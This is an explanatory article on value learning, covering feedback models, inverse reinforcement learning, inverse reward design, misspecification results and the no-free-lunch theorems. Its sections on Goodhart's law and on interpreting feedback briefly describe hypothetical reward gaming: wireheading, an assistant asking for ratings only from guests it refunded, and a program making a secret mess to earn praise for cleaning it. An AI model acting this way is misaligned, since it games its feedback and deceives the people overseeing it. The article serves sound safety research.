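# Learning values at several levels: what people value, how candidate values are scored, and how evidence about values is read

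## The three levels of learning about values

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from evidence, so that its designers don't have to write those values down. The evidence can be anything people do or say that bears on their values, including choices, demonstrations, ratings, corrections, rules and passing remarks. The machine tries to learn a value function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or actions according to how good they are. When the rule scores single steps, researchers call it a reward function.

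One reason to have machines learn values is that writing values down tends to go badly. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, argues that even small errors in a hand-written definition of good behaviour can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is particularly good at using data to find the correct hypothesis among a vast number of them. A machine that learns values still needs a way to score candidate value functions and a way to read the evidence, and its designers can either fix each of these or let the machine learn it too.

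Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, centred a research agenda on this choice. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski (2020) asked what it would take for a system to learn at all of these levels. The post became the first of ten in the series *Pointing at Normativity*.

### One remark about a hotel

Suppose an assistant program books hotels for one user. It chooses a converted lighthouse, and the user's only comment is that the place was "weird". Demski uses the same word to show how imprecise human feedback is, because people who say "weird" often mean unusual and sometimes mean bad. The comment is feedback, meaning evidence that the user gives the system on purpose, and the assistant has to use it when booking the next hotel.

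With only two candidate value functions, the user either enjoys unusual hotels or wants plain ones. Earlier bookings make the first slightly more likely, say 60% to 40%. To learn from the remark, the assistant also needs a feedback model, which is an assumption about how a person's values are linked to the evidence that person produces. Here, it specifies how likely each kind of user would be to call a lighthouse "weird".

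Write V for a candidate value function, D for the evidence and I for the feedback model. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes the probability of V after the evidence proportional to P(D | V, I) × P(V): how well V predicts the evidence, times how plausible V was beforehand. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the most probable value function is then the V that minimises

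L(V; D) = −log P(D | V, I) − log P(V)

The loss, L, scores candidates during learning, and lower scores are better. Its first term is large when V makes the evidence surprising, and its second is large when V was implausible before any evidence. Some invented numbers, with natural logarithms, show how much the scores depend on I.

| Assumed reading of "weird" | Chance of the remark if the user enjoys unusual hotels | Chance of the remark if the user wants plain hotels | Loss for "enjoys unusual" | Loss for "wants plain" |
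|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually means "bad" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.81 | 1.43 |
| Means "unusual" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.61 |

If "weird" usually means bad, the assistant should now assign an 80% probability to the user preferring plain hotels. If it means unusual, the remark is no evidence about the user's taste, and the probability that they prefer lighthouses stays at 60%. The next booking therefore differs between the two rows, even though the user, the word and the prior probabilities are the same.

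### Learning the values, the loss and the reading

The formula contains three things a machine could learn. The most familiar project is to learn V while L and I stay fixed. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a case of this, using a task and models from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025). A simulated traveller has hidden weights on departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Over five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, and after each round it sees which flight the traveller preferred. The benchmark is an ideal Bayesian assistant, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Before any tuning, Gemma-2 9B, a small language model from 2024, matched the ideal recommendation at close to the chance rate of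 one in three. Tuning on the traveller's true choices raised the match to 69%, and tuning on the ideal assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. Models of this kind can evidently learn to infer V. But the researchers built the traveller to pick the highest-scoring flight every time, and the ideal assistant updates only its beliefs about the traveller's weights, so it could not learn that a particular traveller chooses carelessly at certain times of day.

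Learning L means changing the rule that ranks the candidates. The prior P(V) is one part of that rule. An assistant with records of many other travellers might learn that people who book one lighthouse usually want a plain hotel next time, and so start with a different prior. Designers can also add terms outside Bayes' rule, such as a penalty on value functions that would justify expensive, non-refundable bookings. In *Machines learning values*, the philosopher Petersen (2020) points to the difficulty with learning at this level, which is that comparing two candidates for a final value requires a further standard. L is such a standard, and a machine that is to learn L needs another standard to judge candidates for L.

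The remaining project is to learn I. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, show what is at stake with a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight happens to be the expensive one. A system that treats the sentence only as a way of pointing at a flight will guess that the customer may like expensive JetBlue flights. A system that also treats it as a description will notice that the customer named the airline and left out the price, and will stay unsure about price. Lin and colleagues put both readings into one feedback model,

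P(remark | values) = α × P(remark as a pointer) + (1 − α) × P(remark as a description),

where α is the weight on the flight at hand. They collected 2,568 remarks from paid participants in 813 booking games, and their combined model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that took language only as a description of actions. They could train the parts of this reading from examples because they had handed each participant a set of preferences in advance. An ordinary hotel guest comes with no such label.

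For a Bayesian learner, I is one part of L. Changing how "weird" is read changes the loss of every candidate, as the table shows, so learning the reading is one way of learning the loss. The two levels are still worth distinguishing, because a designer can revise the prior without changing the reading, and many learners are not Bayesian and have no explicit I. For example, a program that fits a value function to star ratings by squared error has an explicit loss, but it only implicitly assumes that the stars mean what they appear to mean.

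A machine can also learn V and I together. Suppose the assistant starts by giving the two readings of "weird" equal probability. After the user's remark, the probability of "unusual" rises to about 63%, because the remark was more likely overall under that reading. The user then books the lighthouse again. If people who enjoy unusual hotels rebook half the time and people who want plain ones rebook a tenth of the time, the probability of "unusual" rises to 76%, and the probability that the user enjoys unusual hotels rises from 45% to 80%. The booking is evidence about both the user's taste and what the user means by "weird". This calculation works only because the assistant's interpretation of rebookings stayed fixed. An employer may have chosen and paid for the second stay, and the assistant would need a further assumption about how employers behave to allow for this.

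Demski uses the term "meta-value learning" for learning how value learning should be done, and above all how to interpret the evidence. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) uses the same name for an unrelated method in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which evaluates the joint behaviour of several learning agents by the discounted returns of their future learning steps.

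### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the main reason to distrust a fixed target, even though choosing L and I carefully once and leaving them alone would be simpler. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A proxy can match what people want in ordinary cases and still diverge from it in the rare, extreme cases that a strong optimiser seeks out.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea to a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary economics in 1975, which Keith Hoskin reformulated and Marilyn Strathern made popular. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how it works. A system can give three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the better two 49% of the time and the worst 2% of the time. A proxy scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and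 0.64, because it mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that the worst answer has a lot of. Across the system's usual output the proxy looks reasonable, since it ranks the two common answers correctly and tends to rise with quality. But always choosing the answer with the highest score lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.4.

How often this happens depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are and how capable the optimiser is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a benign case in which extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy, so harder optimisation keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will bring about a catastrophe unless the proxy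 contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy with very little information can still improve on the present state of things. The risk grows with the strength of the search, so a program that ranks thirty hotels in Lisbon is probably safe.

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2021) describes the mismatch between what designers mean, which is that good things lie roughly in a certain direction, and what they tell the optimiser, which is that good things are precisely *this*. Demski adds that machines also optimise loss functions. Learning the value function therefore does not avoid Goodhart's law, because an imperfect rule for scoring value functions can create big problems too.

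### Pushing the specification problem back

*Learning Normativity* begins with designers who try to specify the value function directly. This fails because they do not know what to write, and Demski expects a strong optimiser to exploit anything they can write. If they have the machine learn human values instead, they must specify how it should learn. Mistakes here can lead to wireheading, in which a system takes control of the signal meant to measure its success, or to manipulation of the people who give feedback. For example, a hotel assistant that defined a good stay as a five-star rating could score very well by requesting ratings only from guests it had just refunded. Even where such tricks are impossible, behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person values, according to the "no-free-lunch" results of the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong.

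Armstrong's remedy is to give the learner the right prior information about people. But someone has to supply that information, and if the machine is to learn it from people too, that learning needs its own loss function. Demski thinks each step back gains something but leaves a new specification problem one level up. The gain is supposed to come from people being able to offer a roughly right loss function, and some useful feedback, at each level they let the machine learn. That seems plausible for the first few steps, but the argument rests on examples, and the agenda contains no measurement of how much any step helps.

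The first reader to comment under Shah's post had made a similar complaint two years earlier, that pointing a machine at human data does not avoid the complexity of human values, even though a short instruction can take in a great deal of data. Many goals fit the same actions, and anyone who looks inside the brain instead has to know how to interpret what is there. The data do not determine the interpretation, so somebody must specify it and can specify it wrongly.

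Demski's levels start lower than the formula's. In a discussion of the 2021 post, the first level is information about the object level (which hotel to book), the second is information about the value function, and the third is information about how to learn the value function. The third level includes both L and I. *Learning Normativity* also combines them. It uses the term "meta-value-learning" in a passage on learning the loss that scores loss functions, and Demski explains the term as learning how to interpret evidence. A review of the agenda by Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman (2021) separates the strands more clearly, into unreliable feedback, unreliable values and unreliable learning processes, which correspond closely to I, V and L.

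### Learning without a perfect standard

Demski argues that a machine could learn something worthwhile even if nobody can supply a perfect target at any level, because people learn language this way. Children hear speech full of mistakes, and they mostly learn to tell the mistakes from correct usage. Competent speakers can usually, but not always, say whether a sentence is right, and they are better at recognising good usage than at producing it. The grammar rules people can state hold in most cases but never in all of them, which is why linguists are still working on them. Nearly everyone learns correct usage, even though texts, speakers and rulebooks are only good evidence about it and none is the final authority.

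Demski calls the general target "normativity", meaning correct behaviour in the sense people convey with the word "should". It is broader than a person's values, because norms emerge from complicated negotiation between people and need not maximise anything. The hotel example still fits the comparison with language. Past bookings resemble the corpus of ordinary speech, and both include mistakes. Remarks such as "weird" resemble a speaker's verdict on a sentence. A stated rule such as "never anything near a motorway" resembles a rule of grammar, and the user would break it for a lighthouse they liked enough.

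Jérémy objected that language has no single correct usage for a learner to approach. Each genre has its own conventions, and journalism and fiction, for example, treat facts differently. A system with superhuman command of language would have to beat people at many separate tasks, each with its own norms. This objection weakens the idea that one hidden standard lies behind all the imperfect evidence. It does much less to weaken the claim that learning can succeed without a perfect standard. It may even make the comparison between language and values more apt, since a business traveller and a honeymooner also want different things from a hotel.

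A more awkward difference is that the assistant's mistakes are harder to notice. A child who misuses a word is usually talking to somebody who notices, but a user whose assistant has misread "weird" sees a list of pleasant, ordinary hotels and has no particular reason to ask why the lighthouses are missing.

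## Learning values with a fixed reading of the evidence

Most value learning researchers choose the feedback model in advance and don't let the machine revise it. When the machine infers values from behaviour over many steps, they call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to behaviour.

### The choice model

The method starts with a choice set, which contains everything the person could have chosen. It also needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of each choice under each candidate value function. The most common likelihood is the Boltzmann model:

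P(c | V, β) = exp(β V(c)) / Σ exp(β V(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The number β describes how reliably people choose what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the option they value most. If β is negative, they tend to choose what they value least. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each candidate, as in the hotel example.

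*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for the exponential form. If a designer knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes nothing more. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

A small example shows how much the inference depends on β. A user values either A at 1 and B at 0, or the reverse, and each hypothesis starts at 50%. The user then picks A three times. With β = 1, a user who values A picks it with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.731, and a user who values B picks A with probability 0.269. Three picks of A therefore have probability 0.391 if the user values A and 0.019 if the user values B, so the probability that the user values A rises to 0.953.

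| Assumed β | Chance of picking A if the user values A | Chance of picking A if the user values B | Probability that the user values A, after three picks of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.047 |

As with the word "weird", the assumed reading determined the result. A negative β would fit somebody who had mixed up two buttons. More evidence doesn't correct a wrong sign. After n picks of A, the odds that the user values A are exp(nβ) to one, so a learner that wrongly assumes β = −1 gives the truth a probability of about 0.00005 after ten picks. The learner can't work out the sign of β from the picks alone, because a user who values A with β = 1 and a user who values B with β = −1 pick A equally often. This is a simple case of Armstrong's "no-free-lunch" results.

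### One form for many kinds of feedback

People often give evidence about what they value by pushing a robot's arm aside, switching it off or telling it to keep off the rug. Jeon and colleagues treat these as choices too, and fit them to the same formula by adding a grounding function, ψ, which maps each thing the person could have done to some behaviour of the machine. The mapping is necessary because the reward function, r, scores behaviour, not sentences or pushes. The likelihood of a choice c is then proportional to exp(β r(ψ(c))), and Jeon and colleagues call any feedback that fits this form a "reward-rational choice".

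In the table, a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a robot's path across a room.

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Any trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Any push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
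| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Staying put for the remaining time, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Any instruction the person could have given | An even mixture of the trajectories that obey it |
| Approval or disapproval | Either button | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |

A robot arm is carrying a cup over a laptop, and its owner corrects its path by pushing the arm twenty centimetres to the left. The robot's program finds the path closest to the old one that passes through the new position. It then assumes that the owner probably prefers this path to the ones other pushes would have produced. From this it can learn something about cups and laptops in general, whereas a simpler program would only change its current path.

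What a choice shows about a person's values depends on the options they were choosing from. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The model infers this by comparing the instruction with others the person could have given. Nobody observes the full set of options in such cases, and the designers may guess it wrongly. For example, a hotel guest may have looked only at the first page of results. A learner that assumes the guest considered every hotel in the city will treat the booking as evidence against places the guest never saw.

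Even a plain approval button can be interpreted in several ways. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, argues that every algorithm for learning from a teacher rests on some interpretation of the teacher, whether or not its designer wrote one down. A program that treats approval as a reward to collect has a reason to learn slowly if its teacher approves often during a lesson and stops when it ends. It might also make a mess in secret so that the teacher will praise it for cleaning up. A program that treats each press as a comment on its last action has no such reason. Cederborg describes an experiment in which an agent moved to a bad location and then took a series of good actions back to its starting point. Teachers tended to give more approval than disapproval over the loop, so a program that maximised approval would repeat it.

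The version of this method with the widest use today is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with two options. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, point to language models as the application that made this kind of learning prominent. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward function by minimising −log P, which is the evidence term of the loss L from the hotel example. They then train the language model to score well on that reward function. With comparisons alone, doubling every reward and halving β changes no probability, so developers can set β to 1 and lose nothing. They still assume that β is positive and that raters choose answers for their quality. If tired raters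 pick the longer answer without reading it, the fitted reward function will give points for length.

### A written reward function as evidence

Designers sometimes write a reward function by hand, and the usual program treats it as the definition of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as one more piece of evidence about what they want. In the paper's running example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass, but she doesn't think of lava. The robot later encounters lava, and if it follows the written function literally, it will drive through the lava whenever that is the shorter way.

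The feedback model in inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write functions that work well in the environment they have in mind. If w̃ stands for the written weights, w\* for the weights the designer really has and M̃ for the environment the designer was thinking of, then

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[true reward, by w\*, of a robot that follows w̃ in M̃])

The environment Alice had in mind contains no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there. The function Alice wrote is therefore not evidence for either. The robot should remain unsure about lava and fairly sure about grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the calculation by having the robot work out how it would behave in M̃ under the written function, then run inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour. The number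 β represents how much the designers trust Alice.

A robot that maximises expected reward can replace all the candidate reward functions with their average, so being unsure which one is right doesn't change what it does. The experiments therefore used cautious planning, in which the robot chose the path with the best worst case over a sample of plausible reward functions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot received only fifty raw numbers for each square and had no lava detector. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written function literally. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

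Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The robot interprets Alice more sensibly than if it took her literally, but its way of interpreting her is just as fixed. The robot has to know which environment Alice had in mind, and it assumes that designers' mistakes are random. The model doesn't fit a designer who makes the same mistake every time, such as always undervaluing other people's lawns.

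### What a wrong reading costs

Nobody has an accurate model of human choice, so every fixed feedback model is misspecified to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong a model can be before the values inferred with it become misleading, assuming the learner has unlimited data. They suppose that the person behaves according to one model while the learner assumes another, and they judge the inferred reward function by two standards. The first requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward function, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The second is stricter and requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true function does.

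The Boltzmann model tolerates error comparatively well. A learner that uses it still finds the optimal policies if people take every action occasionally and the best action most often, whatever the exact probabilities. By the stricter standard, the only error the model tolerates is a wrong value of β, and only if the real and assumed values are both positive. In the example with A and B, learners that assume β = 1 and β = 5 both conclude that the user prefers A and differ only in their confidence. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error, even by the easier standard.

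None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the rate at which rewards lose value to people the later they come. Suppose a hotel guest halves the value of anything a day away and is indifferent between a plain room tonight and a suite tomorrow. The suite is then worth two plain rooms to the guest, but a learner that assumes a discount of 10% a day will conclude that it is worth only 1.11. If the learner then has to choose, for the same night, between the suite and a plain room with a breakfast worth half a plain room, it will book the plain room with breakfast, although the guest wants the suite. The standard models are also not robust to wrong assumptions about how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate found the result for discount rates surprising, because researchers usually choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

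These results require an exact match, but a nearly correct discount rate might still give a nearly correct order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between two reward functions, which is zero only when both functions order all policies the same way. They worked out exactly how much a person's behaviour can differ from the assumed model before the error passes a given threshold. Even by this looser standard, they found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

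Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with an even harsher theorem. It covers tasks with continuous actions, such as deciding how hard to fire a thruster. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only in a tiny window around the actions that happen to be in the data. In one illustration, a person with certain values is a billion times more likely to act inside that window than the model assumes. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in this way.

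Their second theorem excludes such people by assuming that choice probabilities respond smoothly to values. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made somebody less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make vanilla more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most 2/c times the average gap between real and assumed behaviour, where c measures how sharply the evidence picks out one answer, so better models of people give a tighter limit on the error. The smoothness condition can fail in ordinary tasks, though, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

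They also tested the idea on people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and a program learned to imitate them. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they played. The researchers started it with a model of a nearly perfect pilot, then gradually mixed in the imitation of the volunteers. As the model came closer to how the volunteers played, the error in the inferred position fell, and there was no sign of a small modelling error causing a disastrous result.

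That is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer. The same was true in the accompanying grid-world tests, where the number was the value of reaching a goal. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by squared differences. By that measure, values of 1 for A and 0 for B are far from values of 100 and 0, though both lead to the same choices. Values of 0.01 and 0 are very close to values of 0 and 0.01, though the preference is reversed. The two sets of results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate study what a designer can guarantee across all reward functions, while Hong and colleagues report what happened in a few tasks. For a system that will optimise hard over values with many parts, the lack of a guarantee seems more important.

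A learner can sometimes infer values better from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. It used 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each, and allowed 64 possible reward functions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and knew exactly which bias the simulated person had. At 30 steps, the learner did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one in at least one setting of every kind of bias except one based on prospect theory.

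Biased people with different values sometimes behave differently where rational people would all behave alike. In one driving example, a rational driver stuck behind other traffic takes the same route whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, and one who doesn't stays in lane, so an observer can tell them apart.

The benefit depends on the learner having a model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as noisily rational, it could do worse than a learner that ignored the evidence and kept its prior. The example with A and B shows how this can happen. If the user values A, a learner that assumes β = −1 ends with a probability of 0.047 on the truth, while one that ignores the picks stays at 0.5. But assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still beat treating people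 as noisily rational. A designer may therefore gain a good deal from a rough model of the right kind of bias.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. An experimenter who asked volunteers to describe theirs would still need a feedback model to interpret the answers.

### Several kinds of feedback at once

If one kind of feedback is easy to misread, an obvious remedy is to use several. Jeon and colleagues multiply the likelihoods together, on the assumption that each piece of feedback depends only on the person's values and not on the other pieces:

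P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, β₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, βₙ)

A wrong positive β matters more with several kinds of feedback than with one, because each β then works as a weight, and the designers' choice of weights can reverse the answer. Suppose the user from the earlier example books A three times and then chooses B once in a survey. If bookings and survey answers both have β = 1, the probability that the user values A is 0.88. If the designers trust surveys more and give them β = 5, the probability is 0.12.

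The kinds of feedback also differ in how much they reveal. In small tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful feedback to request at first, and comparisons became more useful later. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. With five queries, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each demonstration implies that many alternatives were worse. With unlimited data, comparisons ruled out the most. Even unlimited feedback from a single environment left some ambiguity, which only feedback from environments that work differently could remove. Their analysis still uses the reward-rational choice model and treats people as almost perfectly rational.

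Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tried a larger mixture: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and preferences between such descriptions. They simulated all six types in ten environments, including running robots, a robot arm and motorway driving, and trained a separate reward function on each type. Averaging the six reward functions gave mixed results. The average matched the best single type in HalfCheetah, where a two-legged figure learns to run, but did no better than a typical single type in Walker2d, a similar task.

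How closely a learned reward function matched the true reward did not reliably predict how well an agent trained on it performed. In a task with a humanoid figure, agents came close to expert performance with reward functions that correlated poorly with the true one. In a task with a four-legged figure, the correlation was high but the agents performed badly. Good performance on a task is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned the values behind it.

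Baur and colleagues avoid averaging by fitting one reward function to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. Their system, MAVRL, uses a separate likelihood for each type of evidence. A neural network estimates the reward of every action and how uncertain that estimate is. The table gives average scores over ten runs, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the score of an agent trained on the true reward.

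| Environment | Best single type of feedback | Its score | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | Stops | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | Demonstrations | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | Comparisons | 78.3 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging a jointed pendulum) | Demonstrations | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | Demonstrations | 115.7 | 93.5 |

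Combining feedback types clearly helped in the three grids but not in the other tasks, where one type was already enough. The combined learner also received more total feedback. When Baur and colleagues held that total fixed, a single informative type often beat a mixture of many types in the grids, but in the control tasks mixtures did at least as well as the best single type. Joint fitting looks better than averaging separate reward functions, which scored only 54.9 in the cliff grid and 59.9 in Lunar Lander. The recovered values were still far from complete. On a measure where 0 means equivalent to the true reward, the combined learner scored 0.481 in the cliff grid, even though its agent behaved perfectly there.

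MAVRL also offers some protection against misreading feedback. In two of the grids, Baur and colleagues made one kind of feedback behave differently from what the learner assumed. When comparisons were noisier than expected in the sparse grid, agents using comparisons alone kept only 25% of their usual score, while agents using all four types of feedback kept 90%. Unexpected noise in the demonstrations did much more damage to the combined learner, which kept 38% of its score in one grid and 50% in the other. Each grid had only one demonstration, so the learner had little to check it against. Some of the loss must come from the noise itself, which would hurt even a learner that knew about it.

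MAVRL removes the hand-tuned weights between types of feedback, but its designers still make many of the same judgements when they specify the likelihoods. They set one β for comparisons and another for demonstrations. For ratings, the system can fit the cutpoints between grades, but the designers choose the form of the raters' noise. For stops, they set how strict the supervisor is and how quickly the supervisor forgets old mistakes. Baur and colleagues note that a learner could infer these noise settings too, given plausible priors, and researchers have begun to train parts of the feedback model from examples. The form of each likelihood would still be fixed. For example, Baur and colleagues' formula for stops makes the chance of a stop depend only on the machine's accumulated mistakes, so if a supervisor presses the button because the phone is ringing, the learner will treat the stop as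 evidence that the machine did something wrong.

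## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a machine cannot learn both what people value and where they go wrong just by watching them, however long it watches. So a machine cannot avoid the risk of a fixed reading of the evidence by working out its own reading from behaviour alone.

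### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which maps reward functions to policies. The planner represents everything between wanting something and doing it, including forgetfulness, false beliefs and bad habits. In the terms used so far, a planner is a feedback model for behaviour, like the Boltzmann model with a particular β. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

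Suppose a hotel guest books a lighthouse whenever one is available. All four of these pairs predict the guest's bookings perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest score | Lighthouses are good | The guest gets what they want |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest score | Lighthouses are bad | The guest gets it wrong every time |
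| Indifferent: books lighthouses whatever the reward function | Everything is worth zero | The guest has a habit and no preferences |
| Distractible: takes the best action unless a photograph is striking | Quiet rooms are good | The guest wants quiet, but the photographs of lighthouses mislead them |

An assistant that acted on the reward function in the top row would book another lighthouse, while one that acted on the reward function in the bottom row would look for a quiet inn. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy, which proves the theorem. The bookings are therefore compatible with any values.

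Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes no preference, and watching a rational person in enough different environments can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. Neither fact helps when the person's rationality is unknown, because the theorem already assumes that the machine knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

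The example with A and B shows this numerically. The designers originally fixed β in advance, and its sign determined the answer. Now the learner instead starts by treating β = 1 and β = −1 as equally likely, whatever the user values.

| What the user values | β | Probability at the start | After three picks of A | After ten picks of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.49998 |
| A | −1 | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.00002 |
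| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.00002 |
| B | −1 | 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.49998 |

After ten picks, the learner is almost certain that the user either values A and chooses well or values B and chooses badly. But the total probability that the user values A is 0.5 in every column, and further picks of A will never change it.

A learner that starts 90% sure that β = 1 does reach a conclusion. Its probability that the user values A is 0.86 after three picks and 0.90 after ten. With more picks, this probability approaches but never passes 0.90, the learner's initial confidence in the user's competence.

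*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to two physical theories that make the same predictions. No data can change their relative probability, and a physicist can use either one without loss. An assistant is in a worse position because it has to book a hotel, and the two explanations lead to opposite choices.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists also have endless theories that fit their data, and they usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show, more surprisingly, that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't pick out the intended explanation of a person's behaviour. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

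Start with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. A short extra instruction runs its planner on its reward function, which produces the policy. From the policy, a few more instructions can build any of three "degenerate" pairs:

- an indifferent planner that always returns the policy, with a reward function of zero;
- a greedy planner, which maximises immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
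- an anti-greedy planner, which minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

If the simplest pair takes a million characters of code, a degenerate pair might take a million and a hundred. So the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest, although they contain nothing about the person except the behaviour. The argument requires a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which a single character stands for the intended pair.

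Negating both parts of the intended pair gives another pair that is only a few characters longer or shorter. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats R exactly as p would treat −R. Then −p with −R gives the same policy as p with R, because the two minus signs cancel. So even if a learner found a person's real values, the opposite values would fit the behaviour equally well. Which version is shorter may depend on the programming language, so the difference in length is hardly evidence about the person.

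Several obvious fixes also fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the behaviour it reproduces. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because in each degenerate pair either the planner or the reward function is trivial. If both must have similar complexity, a learner can still treat the person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the others.

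The weakest step is the claim that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments. An accurate account of a person's biases has to be very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would give the size of this effect for each person and product. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and thousands of years of thinking about rationality have produced no simple method for separating values from errors.

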